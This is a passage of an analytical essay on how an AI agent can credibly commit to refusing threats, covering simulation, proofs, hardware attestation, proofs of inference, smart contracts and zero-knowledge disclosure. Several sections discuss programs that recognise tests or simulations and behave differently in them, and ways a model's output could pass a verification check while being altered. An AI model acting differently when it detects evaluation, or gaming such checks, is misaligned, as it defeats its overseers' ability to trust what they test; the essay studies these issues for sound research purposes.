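|---|---|---|
| Threatens without looking | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Refrains without looking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Looks, and threatens only if the target would concede | 4 − c, −4 | −c, 0 |

The value of looking depends on what the threatener already believes. If it is less than 80% sure that the target will refuse, it would threaten without looking, so looking saves it 1 whenever the target would have refused. If it is more than 80% sure, it would refrain without looking, so looking gains it 4 whenever the target would have conceded. Looking is worth most, 0.8, to a threatener that is exactly 80% sure. It is worth only 0.01 to one that thinks one target in a hundred refuses (author's own working), but a refusing target most needs to convince this kind of threatener.

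If looking reduces the threatener's payoff by c, and c is between 0 and 0.8, the two familiar equilibria remain, and the threatener doesn't look in either. In a third, the threatener threatens without looking 40% of the time and looks 60% of the time, while the target refuses with probability c. If c is 0.1, the target refuses only one time in ten, and on average the threatener gets 3.5 and the target gets −4 (author's own working). So the target gains little when the threatener merely has the option to look.

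Even if simulation is free, the bad equilibrium remains, because a threatener that is certain the target will concede loses nothing by not simulating. This changes if someone subsidises simulation so that the threatener makes a slight net gain from it. Kovařík and colleagues show that the simulator then always simulates, which in effect makes the other player the first to commit. They mention threat games among those in which a subsidy removes the simulator's preferred equilibrium. In the threat game here, the target would refuse and get 0 (author's own working).

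*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that a player who wants to be trusted might make its program easier to understand, or even subsidise the cost of simulating it. A target could start by publishing a ready-to-run copy. Paying threateners to simulate it seems less wise, because that would attract people who made threats only to collect the money. A threatener that understood the game might also prefer to commit to never looking at the program. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which free and voluntary simulation leaves the simulator worse off.

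Making simulation easy can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect his savings with a four-letter password. If the other can run a copy of him, she can learn the password and steal the money. He expects this, so he turns down the partnership. A target that holds secrets takes a similar risk when it hands out a copy of itself.

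### Refusing in simulations and in reality

A threatener learns from running the target's code only if the target responds to a simulated threat as it would to a real one. Refusing a simulated threat does the target no harm, so a target that could recognise simulations would refuse in all of them and concede when the threat was real. A threatener that knew this would learn nothing from the run. A target that wants to deter threats is therefore better off if it cannot tell simulated threats from real ones, and it then has to refuse both.

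When the programs that Cooper and colleagues designed run one another, a simulated program cannot tell how many rounds come after its own, much as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. Kovařík and colleagues warn that it may become harder to keep AI agents from noticing when they are being simulated as the agents grow more capable and the situations more complicated.

A target that decides each time by weighing the effects of its act, unlike one that follows a fixed rule, has to estimate how likely it is that the threat is simulated. Suppose that refusing in a simulation would prevent the real threat, and that the target would concede if the real threat came. Refusing then leaves it 4 better off in a simulation and 6 worse off in reality, so it should refuse only if it is more than 60% sure that it is in a simulation (author's own working). Evidence that the threat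 is real could change its decision.

To learn how the target will respond to its threats, the threatener also has to run the target against the threatener's own code rather than a stand-in. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that tests its opponents by running them against a program that always cooperates. An opponent can detect such a stand-in and treat it differently from the program running the test.

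Time limits are another difficulty. The post imagines a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. A threatener built like this would threaten any target whose program took too long to give an answer. If both sides used Oesterheld's method with ε at 1%, and the threatener had time for 100 runs, it would fail to get an answer about 37% of the time (author's own working). One commenter suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it runs. Every program would then stop, but some would stop without an answer.

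### One run covers one threat

Running the target's code shows how it responds to one particular threat. A threatener with only one threat in mind may need nothing more, and running the code may be easier than checking a proof. If the code doesn't randomise, it will give the same answer if it later receives the same input.

However, the target wants to deter every threat, and running its code reveals little about threats that nobody has tried. Suppose that it refuses almost everything but, because of a bug, concedes to one wording in a thousand. A threatener that tries 100 wordings at random has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. One that tries 5,000 has a more than 99% chance of finding a wording that works, which it can then send to collect 4 (author's own working). If it has a copy of the target, it can test the wordings in private.

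A proof that the target refuses every threat would make such a search pointless. A developer without one should at least search for these mistakes before publishing a copy that others can run, but it has to find all of them, because the threatener needs only one.

### Combining runs and proofs

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods, one using proofs and the other simulation. Oesterheld shows that in the Prisoner's Dilemma such programs usually cooperate. Suppose his simulating program meets DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does. If DUPOC cooperates, the simulating program does too, because it either copies DUPOC's move or cooperates without simulating it. So if DUPOC can prove that the simulating program cooperates, then the simulating program does cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so DUPOC finds it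 and both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot needs a small change because it also requires proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector, and Oesterheld's program defects against one only with probability 1 − ε. He therefore changes the requirement to proof that the opponent defects with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε at 5%, they cooperate if θ is 95%, but if θ is 99%, PrudentBot defects and Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself doesn't cooperate with any of these programs.

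Compatibility is less reassuring in the threat game, where the programs can also end up with a threat and a concession. For example, a target that concedes only if it proves that a threat is coming might meet a threatener that runs the target's code and threatens if it concedes. If the threatener refrains with probability ε without running the code, a threat is never certain, so the target finds no proof and refuses, and both get 0. If the threatener threatens with probability ε without running the code, a concession guarantees a threat. By Löb's theorem, the target then finds its proof and concedes (author's own working).

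Simulation solves one problem that proofs could not. A threatener reasoning in PA threatened a target that makes an exception for hopeless cases, because it could not prove that the target's search for the exception would fail. If that search has a fixed limit, a threatener can run it to the end, see the target refuse, and decide not to threaten it (author's own working). Running the search may take a very long time.

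On AXRP, Filan suggested trying to prove the result first and simulating only if that fails. A target can make this easier by publishing a proof and a runnable copy of itself. The proof could cover the small program that refuses any demand classified as a threat. If a neural network classifies the demands, the threatener can test the network by running it (author's own suggestion).

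## Showing that the disclosed code is in control

A threatener can check the target's proof, run its published copy, and still expect a concession, because neither shows which program will answer a real threat. It might have four separate doubts:

- The published code may not be the code that is running.
- The target may replace the code later, or the code may rewrite itself.
- Someone or something outside the code, such as an employee with access to the accounts, may be able to concede anyway.
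- The code may be a neural network whose weights reveal little about what it will do.

If the doubts are independent and the AI would concede if any one of them were correct, the threatener has to be about 95% sure on each point to be more than 80% sure that the AI will refuse (author's own working).

### Changes that the threatener cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a probability distribution over its opponent's possible programs. A rule they call a transparency map turns the opponent's actual program into this distribution. The threatener and the target each have their own map.

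A player has undetectable deviations if it can change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes. More exactly, take any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive about its opponent, and any action. There must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on receiving that belief. The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game, leaving randomised choices aside. The argument is short:

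1. Suppose that two programs form a program equilibrium, but one player could do better in the base game by changing its action while the opponent's action stayed the same.
2. That player has another program that takes the better action and looks the same to the opponent.
3. The opponent's program receives the same input as before, so it acts as before.
4. The player would therefore gain by submitting the other program, and the original pair was not an equilibrium after all. So in any equilibrium, each action is a best reply to the other.
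5. Conversely, programs that always take the actions of a Nash equilibrium still form a program equilibrium, whatever the players observe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out cooperation. In the threat game, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are still "refrain, refuse" and "threaten, concede", as under full transparency, but the target loses its reason to refuse. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of a threat whatever the target's code is. If the threatener can tell refusers from conceders, a refuser loses 0.1 on average and a conceder loses 4. If it can't, a refuser that secretly switches to conceding loses 6 less whenever a threat arrives and provokes no extra threats. Every target would switch, the threatener would expect this, and only "threaten, concede" would remain (author's own working).

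Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version of the theorem, in which a player that can deviate undetectably always plays a best reply in equilibrium, even if its opponent can't. A target that can secretly change its response will therefore concede in any equilibrium where it is threatened, even if it can read the threatener's code.

The theorem applies only if every group of target programs that look alike to the threatener contains both a program that refuses and one that concedes. This suggests that disclosure only has to show the threatener that the target belongs to a group in which every program refuses, even if the threatener can't identify the exact program (author's own working).

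A threatener that tolerates some doubt needs even less. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner, full cooperation became an equilibrium once one type of signal removed 48% of the uncertainty, whereas programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. The figures would differ in the threat game, where the threatener also has a threshold of 80%.

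Black-box tests, in which the threatener sends trial threats and sees only the replies, don't identify such a group. Two programs that give the same answers in every test look alike, even if one concedes to every threat that wasn't tested. Trial threats, like simulated ones, are useless if the target can recognise them. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to notice that someone is testing them.

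More tests don't solve the problem. Suppose the threatener initially thinks that half of all targets would refuse to concede to a real threat. If more than a quarter of the other half can recognise tests and refuse in all of them, no number of tests will make the threatener 80% sure that a target would refuse when the threat is real (author's own working).

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only the chip holds and that the manufacturer vouches for. The threatener can compare this fingerprint with one computed from the disclosed code. If they match, the disclosed code was on that chip when the chip signed the fingerprint.

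Attestation adds little computational overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Attestation reduced the number of requests the chip could handle by 2.9% when it processed 64 at once, and by 15.4% when it processed one at a time.

However, the threatener has to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, the method can fail through the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software, or weak resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Anyone who obtains a signing key can vouch for code that never ran. A threatener may also suspect the manufacturer of favouring the target, for instance if both are in the same country. The method also works only on chips that support it, and according to Song, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium do not.

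A report also goes out of date. If the threatener thinks there is a 1% chance each day that the target will replace its code, a report that initially makes the threatener certain of refusal stops deterring it after 22 days (author's own working). Frequent reports help, but the target has the strongest reason to replace its code just after a threat arrives. The target therefore needs an arrangement in which it still could not concede after replacing its code.

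### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptography can show which model produced a reply without relying on a chip manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. The proof can keep the weights secret, which matters to a target that wants to limit what it discloses.

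Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and parameters are the numbers it learns in training. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), for about 6.4 cents (*Sable*, 2026).

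The table compares this with other measurements from Solberg, Song, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

| System | Model | Parameters (billions) | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 | 16 tokens | 526 s on 32 processor threads |
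| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 | One inference | 388 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | Random samples from one reply | 450 s on one GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 221 s on one GPU (author's calculation) |

Proving is still much slower than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. But a target has to prove only its answers to threats, so even this overhead would be acceptable.

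Methods that require less computation check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a computation and then reveals the values along a path through the network, so it could miss a change elsewhere in the network. If the target has published its weights, the threatener can also re-run the model itself. Song describes several such methods, which require the weights, the full input and the random seed.

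A target could also prove how it trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, using 512 tokens. Such a proof may reassure a threatener that the target did not secretly train the model to concede, but it doesn't show what the model learned.

Work on proofs of inference also shows a weakness in testing a neural network by running it, which is that the same input may not give the same output twice, even without deliberate randomness. Solberg explains that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds differently depending on the software and on how many requests the machine processes together. If this changes one token, everything after it can change too. Solberg therefore proves inference for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which always gives the same result. But this version's most likely next token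 matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. A target that uses such proofs has to run the whole-number version for real decisions, and the threatener has to test that same version.

The threatener should also check which parts of a reply the proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token per proof, which would be enough if the target's whole answer were a single token meaning "refuse" or "concede". Song designed FlashProve-Next to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. By default, it accepts a reply even if almost half of its tokens break the rules. A target could reason for a thousand tokens, change its last token from "refuse" to "concede", and still pass (author's own working). Song acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against such small changes. Solberg's proofs cover every token of the reply and where it stops.

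Even a perfect proof of inference shows only where a reply came from. Song describes the proof as showing that the prover has a valid record of the computation, which doesn't establish what any particular machine did. The target could send a valid proof that its published model refused while another program paid the ransom.

One remedy is to require a proof for conceding instead. A lock would release the target's money only if someone supplied a proof that the published model had decided to concede. If the model always refuses, nobody can supply that proof, whatever else the target runs (author's own suggestion).

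### Smart contracts

A smart contract could lock in the disclosed code. It is a program on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers maintain together. Those computers all run the contract and must agree on the result. Anyone can read the contract, and if its author left no way to change it, the target cannot quietly replace it. If such a contract holds money and contains no instruction to pay a threatener, it shows only which code controls that money.

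A short contract of this kind takes little computation to run. Checking a proof about a large model takes more. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. That is reasonable for a single threatener but a heavy load for a network in which many computers repeat the check. Solberg is working on a way to compress the proofs.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson et al., 2023) describes how such devices fail in practice. The computers that put transactions in order can see pending transactions, simulate the result, and insert their own just before or after. An intermediary that vouches for what agents are running can take a bribe to lie. An attacker can flood the network so that messages don't arrive. A contract that works exactly as written can still receive false information about the outside world.

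False information would be a serious problem for a contract that penalises concessions instead of preventing them. The target could pay a deposit that it would forfeit if it conceded, but the contract could enforce this only if the concession were reported to it. A threatener that wants its payoff of 4 has a strong incentive to help the target pay in secret.

The size of the deposit also matters. Sun and colleagues warn that relying on penalties fails when payoffs are occasionally extreme. They cite incidents in which attackers exploited this, causing a loss of $20 million. In the threat game, a penalty of just over 6 is normally enough, but if the target unexpectedly lost 100 instead of 10 by refusing a threat, the deposit would have to be worth more than 96 (author's own working).

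*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies a commitment device that binds agents to a joint plan only if all of them accept it. Such a device can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a threatener would decline any plan in which the target refuses to concede, so the target needs a device that it can use alone.

### What a network's weights reveal

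If the target is a neural network, attestation and cryptography can show at most that the published weights produce its answers. The threatener still has to work out from those weights whether the network will refuse.

Nobody can test every possible input to prove that a network will refuse all threats. One model that Song tested has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which allows more than 10^518 different messages of 100 tokens. At Solberg's price for a 4,096-token request, proving that a network refuses a million different threats would cost about $64,000 and leave almost all of these messages untested (author's own calculation).

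Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its outputs, for example by finding patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. A researcher might find a pattern that appears when the network reads a threat, and show that this pattern makes refusal more likely. That would be evidence that the network usually refuses threats it recognises. To prove that it never concedes, the researcher would also have to rule out every other route from an input to a concession, which no current method can do for a large language model. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help agents reason about one another, but they study short programs and leave the extension to large networks for future work.

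Partial evidence might still bring the threatener's confidence above 80%. But if researchers can identify the internal pattern that leads to refusal, a threatener who has the weights can search for threats that don't trigger it. Tools for identifying this pattern may therefore convince a casual threatener but also help a determined one find a threat the AI won't refuse (author's own assessment).

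### A small program that holds the key

The target can avoid this problem by taking the final decision away from the network. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that AIs might make credible commitments by "deploying subagents that are bound to auditable instructions". In the threat game, the subagent could be a few dozen lines of code. The network would read messages and negotiate, but only the subagent could hand anything over.

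The target must convince the threatener that it has no other way to pay. Suppose payments require a digital key. The target cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a key it once held. But a program on attested hardware can create a new key that nobody else has seen, and the threatener can check in the published code that the program never reveals it. If the target replaces the program, the new one doesn't get the key. The threatener then has to trust the hardware but not the target (author's own suggestion).

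The small program also needs a rule for which payments to make. If it relies on the large model to recognise threats, a threatener can get paid by wording its demand so that the model mistakes it for an ordinary bill. A stricter program could pay only the recipients on a fixed list. The threatener can verify this rule without knowing anything about the model, but the target loses honest business with people who aren't on the list. If the target would otherwise concede to one threat every ten years, the list is worth having as long as it prevents these threats and the lost business costs less than 0.4 a year (author's own working).

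According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, some agreements between AIs may require each side to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. This is easy for a program that always refuses, because its response never changes. The Center also asks whether an agent could sometimes avoid such checks by delegating fully to an AI with a new goal. Others would then need to verify only the change of goal. But if that AI is a large neural network, its goal may be as hard to read from the weights as its policy.

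A target should set up its program and publish the evidence well before it expects a threat, in a form that a threatener can check quickly. Otherwise, the two may make conflicting commitments, as in the Center's example, where two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

The people responsible for the target will probably want to be able to intervene. They can keep the power to shut down the program without weakening deterrence, as long as the money stays locked after a shutdown. They could also keep the power to change the rule, but only after a fixed delay. The delay would have to be longer than a threatener could maintain its threat, or the threatener would wait for the change. It would also slow the correction of honest mistakes (author's own suggestion).

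Even an incomplete lock is useful. If the program locks away nine tenths of what the threatener could gain, the threatener can extract at most 0.4 from what the target still controls. It then needs to be only about 29% sure that the target will refuse to hand over the rest to be deterred, compared with 80% before (author's own working).

If a small program placed over a large model controls everything a threatener might want, the threatener has good reason to believe that the program will prevent concessions. But if the model can get around the program, for example by using another account or persuading an employee to pay, the threatener still has to judge how the model will behave. Such a program is most convincing when the threatener demands digital money, and much less so when the demand is for control of a computer network, because people with physical access to the machines can hand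 them over regardless of the code.

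## Choosing how much to disclose

A threatener that inspects the target's code to see what controls the money may also learn things it can use against the target. A program that always refuses contains little that a threatener could exploit, but many targets would contain more, such as an exception for very large harms or a neural network with undiscovered mistakes.

### What full disclosure gives away

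Suppose the target refuses unless the threatened harm exceeds 50 units. The exception seems reasonable, because few threateners can do that much damage and refusing one that can would be terrible. As in the threat game, the target loses 4 units and the threatener gains 4 if the target concedes, and a threatener that carries out its threat loses a tenth of the harm it does.

While the exception is secret, a threatener that believes the target always refuses makes no threat. One that suspects an exception could threaten 51 units of harm, but it would gain 4 if the target conceded and lose 5.1 if the target refused, so it would have to be more than 56% sure of a concession. Once it has read the code, it is certain that the target will concede. It threatens 51, gains 4 and never has to carry out the threat, and the target loses 4 instead of nothing (author's own working).

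Something similar happened to Goethe. He wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023, *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*).

The target could remove the exception, but it would then lose 51 instead of 4 whenever someone made such a threat anyway. If publishing the exception would attract a threat every time, removing it is better only if people would still make fewer than about 8% of those threats. The target could also concede at random to a threat of 51. If it conceded slightly less than 56% of the time, the threatener would lose on average by making the threat, and the target could publish this rule. The target's average loss from such a threat would be about 25. All this relies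 on the threatener losing a lot by carrying out a large threat, which may not be true of an attack by software. If the threatener lost only 1 by carrying out a threat of 51, the target could concede at most 20% of the time, and its average loss would be about 42 (author's own working).

The code also shows what the target values. A threatener that knows how much weight the target gives to each kind of harm can pick one that matters greatly to the target and is easy to inflict. Even from a single number, such as a threshold of 50, a threatener might work out how bad the target thinks a concession would be. Canetti and colleagues point out a similar problem in sales, where a buyer who knows what a seller believes about demand can often work backwards from the seller's best price to its costs.

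Finally, full disclosure helps a threatener find inputs that make the target fail. The threatener can search for wordings that the target misreads and for limits on the target's computation. If the target analyses each demand for a fixed number of steps and then falls back on a default, a threatener that knows the number can write a demand just complicated enough to trigger the default.

### Proving one property and nothing else

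Instead of publishing its code, the target could prove that its decision procedure has one stated property and reveal nothing else. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without giving the reader any further information. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) describe such a method for secret programs in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*. Applied to a refusal rule, it would work roughly as follows:

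1. The target publishes a cryptographic commitment to its program. This is a string of numbers that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the program from it, and the target cannot later swap in a different program.
2. The target publishes the property, for example that the program refuses every demand backed by a harm of up to 50 units.
3. It finds an ordinary proof that its program has this property.
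4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a program that matches the commitment and has the property.
5. The threatener checks this second proof without seeing the program. If the statement is false, the check fails except with negligible probability.

Canetti and colleagues also have the owner of the committed rule prove, each time it produces an outcome, that the outcome came from that rule. They show that this is possible for any rule and any property if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

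Their simplest example is a seller with a secret price. The buyer says how much it would pay, and if the price is higher, the seller proves this without revealing the price. A target with a secret threshold of 50 could use the same method to prove that its threshold is at least 30 (author's own application):

1. Everyone agrees on two random numbers, g and h, and does all the arithmetic modulo a very large prime.
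2. The target writes its threshold in binary, as 110010. For each digit, it picks a secret random exponent ρ and publishes g^ρ if the digit is 0 or h^ρ if it is 1. Both kinds of result look equally random. To pass off a 0 as a 1 later, the target would have to solve a problem whose difficulty protects much of the internet.
3. In binary, 30 is 011110. The threshold is at least 30 if, for every 1 in this number, the threshold has a 1 in the same place or in an earlier place where 30 has a 0.
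4. The threshold starts with a 1 and 30 starts with a 0, so the condition holds for all four 1s. For each of them, the target proves that it knows how to get one of two published numbers as a power of h, without revealing which one.

The threatener learns only that the threshold is at least 30. However, the target must not let the threatener choose which numbers to ask about, because six yes-or-no answers would reveal any threshold between 0 and 63 (author's own working).

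Another protocol has this weakness by design. The target encrypts its code with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets others compute with data they cannot read. The threatener runs a checking program on the encrypted code, and the program signs its answer. The target decrypts the result, confirms that it contains only a signed yes or no, and sends it back. The threatener can trust the answer because the target cannot forge the signature. But the target never learns what the program checked. The target may have agreed to a test of whether it refuses ordinary threats, while the threatener tested whether it would concede to a threat of 51.

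The exact statement being proved matters because the threatener learns nothing else. Canetti and colleagues say that many possible uses of zero-knowledge proofs fail because nobody knows precisely what to prove. Here, the statement would have to cover every possible message, define the harms, and specify that the program answers within a set time and releases nothing. Proving it would still not show that the committed program controls the money, so the target would also need the evidence discussed in the previous section.

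The statement being proved can itself reveal the secret. Berrang and colleagues warn that if the published property fits only one program, anyone can reconstruct that program, however good the cryptography is. A target that proved "refuses up to 50 and concedes above 50" would reveal its threshold. In their method, part of the ordinary proof is also public and can leak information in the same way. They leave open the problem of how to design safe specifications.

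The method also works only for small programs so far. Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems with about 4,000 possible states, or about two million if the program followed simple linear rules. Proving that a program for one network protocol never waits forever took about a minute, and checking the proof took about ten seconds. The method might handle a short program that compares a demand with a threshold, but it cannot handle a large neural network (author's own assessment).

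*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes an alternative that uses fewer resources and relies on secure hardware. A protected area of a chip runs an automated audit of the source code and signs the result together with the code's fingerprint. A second signed record links the source code to the program built from it. A threatener that sees the running program's fingerprint can follow these links to the audit result without seeing any code. The prototype runs a tool that looks for security problems in Python scripts. To support a refusal rule, the tool would instead have to check a proof of refusal, and the threatener would again have to trust the chip's manufacturer (author's own suggestion).

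### What a reader infers from the statement

A threatener may also draw conclusions from what the target chose to prove. If the target proves that it refuses threats of up to 30 units, the threatener may ask why it stopped at 30. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe a classic result called unravelling. Under a range of conditions, players who can prove what they know all act as if everyone had disclosed everything.

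The argument applies to thresholds (author's own working). The target with the highest threshold proves it, because a higher threshold deters more threats. The target with the next highest then has reason to prove its own, to avoid being mistaken for one with a lower threshold, and so on down. A target that proves only that its threshold is at least 30 therefore looks as if its threshold is exactly 30. To avoid this, a target with a threshold of 50 proves 50, and the threatener threatens 51.

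Unravelling can fail if readers are unsure whether a player could have proved more, or if proofs are burdensome to produce. A target can also keep an exception secret if enough other targets have none. Suppose that every target proves that it refuses threats of up to 50, and that a quarter of them would concede to anything larger. The threatener would lose about 2.8 on average by threatening 51, so it makes no threat, and the targets that never concede have no reason to prove anything more. If 60% would concede, the threatener gains 0.36 on average. Each target that never concedes then faces a loss of 51, so it proves that it never concedes, which exposes all the targets that would (author's own working).

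If developers agreed on one standard statement for all targets to prove, a target's choice of statement would reveal less about the target. But a standard statement can protect a target's secret exception only if targets that always refuse are common.

### Disclosing on condition

A player can sometimes benefit from sharing private information with another player that will not misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton study games in which each player has private information, called its type, and knows only the probabilities of the other players' types. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. The first proposes a division, and the second accepts it or fights.

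The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point. Without an inspection, the first country does not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. The second country may therefore refuse to let inspectors in even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army unlikely, it offers too little and they fight, even though both would have preferred a fair division.

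A target whose code reveals a weakness has the same problem. If the target would lose 4 by conceding, but a threatener that read the code could do it 5 worth of damage, the target would do better to disclose nothing and concede (author's own working).

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment device that decides both what to do and whom to inform. Each player submits a device that can read the other players' devices. If the others are the agreed devices, it discloses its owner's type to them and plays its part in an agreed plan. If one player has submitted something else, the device discloses nothing to that player and punishes them. The second country could admit inspectors only if the first country's device will not attack the weak point, and the two countries could agree on a division that reflects their true strength.

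DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem gives two conditions that determine which average payoffs such devices can sustain in equilibrium. Some joint plan must produce the payoffs, and each player, knowing its own type, must expect at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without revealing their types. An earlier theorem by Forges, whose devices could not disclose types, also required that the plan give no player a reason to lie about its type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because players in their model can prove their types, which allows some efficient outcomes that were not possible before.

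The theorem assumes that players can read each other's devices, that the devices bind them, and that nobody can disclose a false type. It also assumes that players share a source of random numbers and the same initial beliefs about how likely each type is. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's AI systems and human institutions lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

The devices in the theorem recognise only the exact devices in the agreed plan, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a more flexible version from programs that run each other. It extends Oesterheld's program, which occasionally cooperates without checking the other program. With a small probability ε, the extended version discloses its type without checking the other programs. Otherwise, it runs them to see whether they disclose and cooperate. A player that submits a different program can gain at most u((1 −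 ε)^−2 − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. If u is 4 and ε is 1%, this is about 0.08 (author's calculation).

The small chance of disclosing a secret may matter more than this bound suggests. A threatener that tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of obtaining the secret at least once (author's own calculation), and the target could not undo the disclosure.

A more basic difficulty is that each agent has to show its code before either decides what to disclose, and the code may already contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, so that agents can show the code for their strategy without revealing that information. Alternatively, both agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices decided. If a copy tried to send out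 anything that the other agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

Like Tennenholtz's folk theorem, this theorem allows both the good and bad outcomes of the threat game, so it does not favour deterrence. Conditions on disclosure also tend to exclude the readers that the target most needs to convince. If a target shows its refusal rule only to programs that prove they will not misuse it, a threatener that reveals nothing about itself never sees the rule and may go ahead with its threat. If more than 40% of threateners did this, the target would do better to concede, as with threateners that never read the code.

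### Experiments with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. Of the eight programs they used, two each take a fixed action, four run the opponent against simple test programs and react to the result, and the other two are DUPOC and CUPOD.

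With full transparency, they found three kinds of equilibrium: everyone cooperates, everyone defects, or the players mix three programs. In the third kind, both players cooperate in 11 of 18 encounters and each gets 1.5 on average. Every fully cooperative equilibrium requires both players to use DUPOC at least a ninth of the time.

Under replicator dynamics, in which successful programs spread, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC survived alongside the program that always cooperates and one that makes whatever move its opponent would make against that program.

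With partial transparency, the distribution that each program receives puts more weight on programs similar to the real opponent. Behavioural signals measure how often two programs act alike, and syntactic signals measure how alike their code is. A program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least its caution level. The experiments varied transparency, the share of uncertainty removed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

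| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges. In those ranges, behavioural signals led populations to cycle, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

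The results depend somewhat on the setup. When Duclaux and colleagues added one program that defects only against DUPOC and another that defects only against CUPOD, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency. The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof that a search failed has to be. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation with full transparency. Under that same assumption, with partial transparency and high caution, cooperative equilibria appeared, disappeared and appeared again as transparency increased. More transparency may therefore not always help, even in this game.

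The experiments suggest that a threatener willing to accept some doubt may not need to see the whole code. They do not show that disclosure would deter the threatener, because a threatener has no reason to help the disclosure succeed, unlike a player looking for a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The measure of transparency also suits threats poorly, because a threatener only needs to know whether the program it faces will refuse, not which program it is. Suppose the target could be any of eight programs, four of which refuse. A signal that reveals only whether the program refuses removes a third of the uncertainty, but that is all the threatener needs. A signal that narrows the eight down to one refuser and one conceder removes two thirds of the uncertainty but leaves the threatener only 50% sure of refusal, so it still threatens (author's own working). A target should therefore choose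 what to disclose by how much the disclosure reveals about whether it will refuse.

### Full code, one property or a condition

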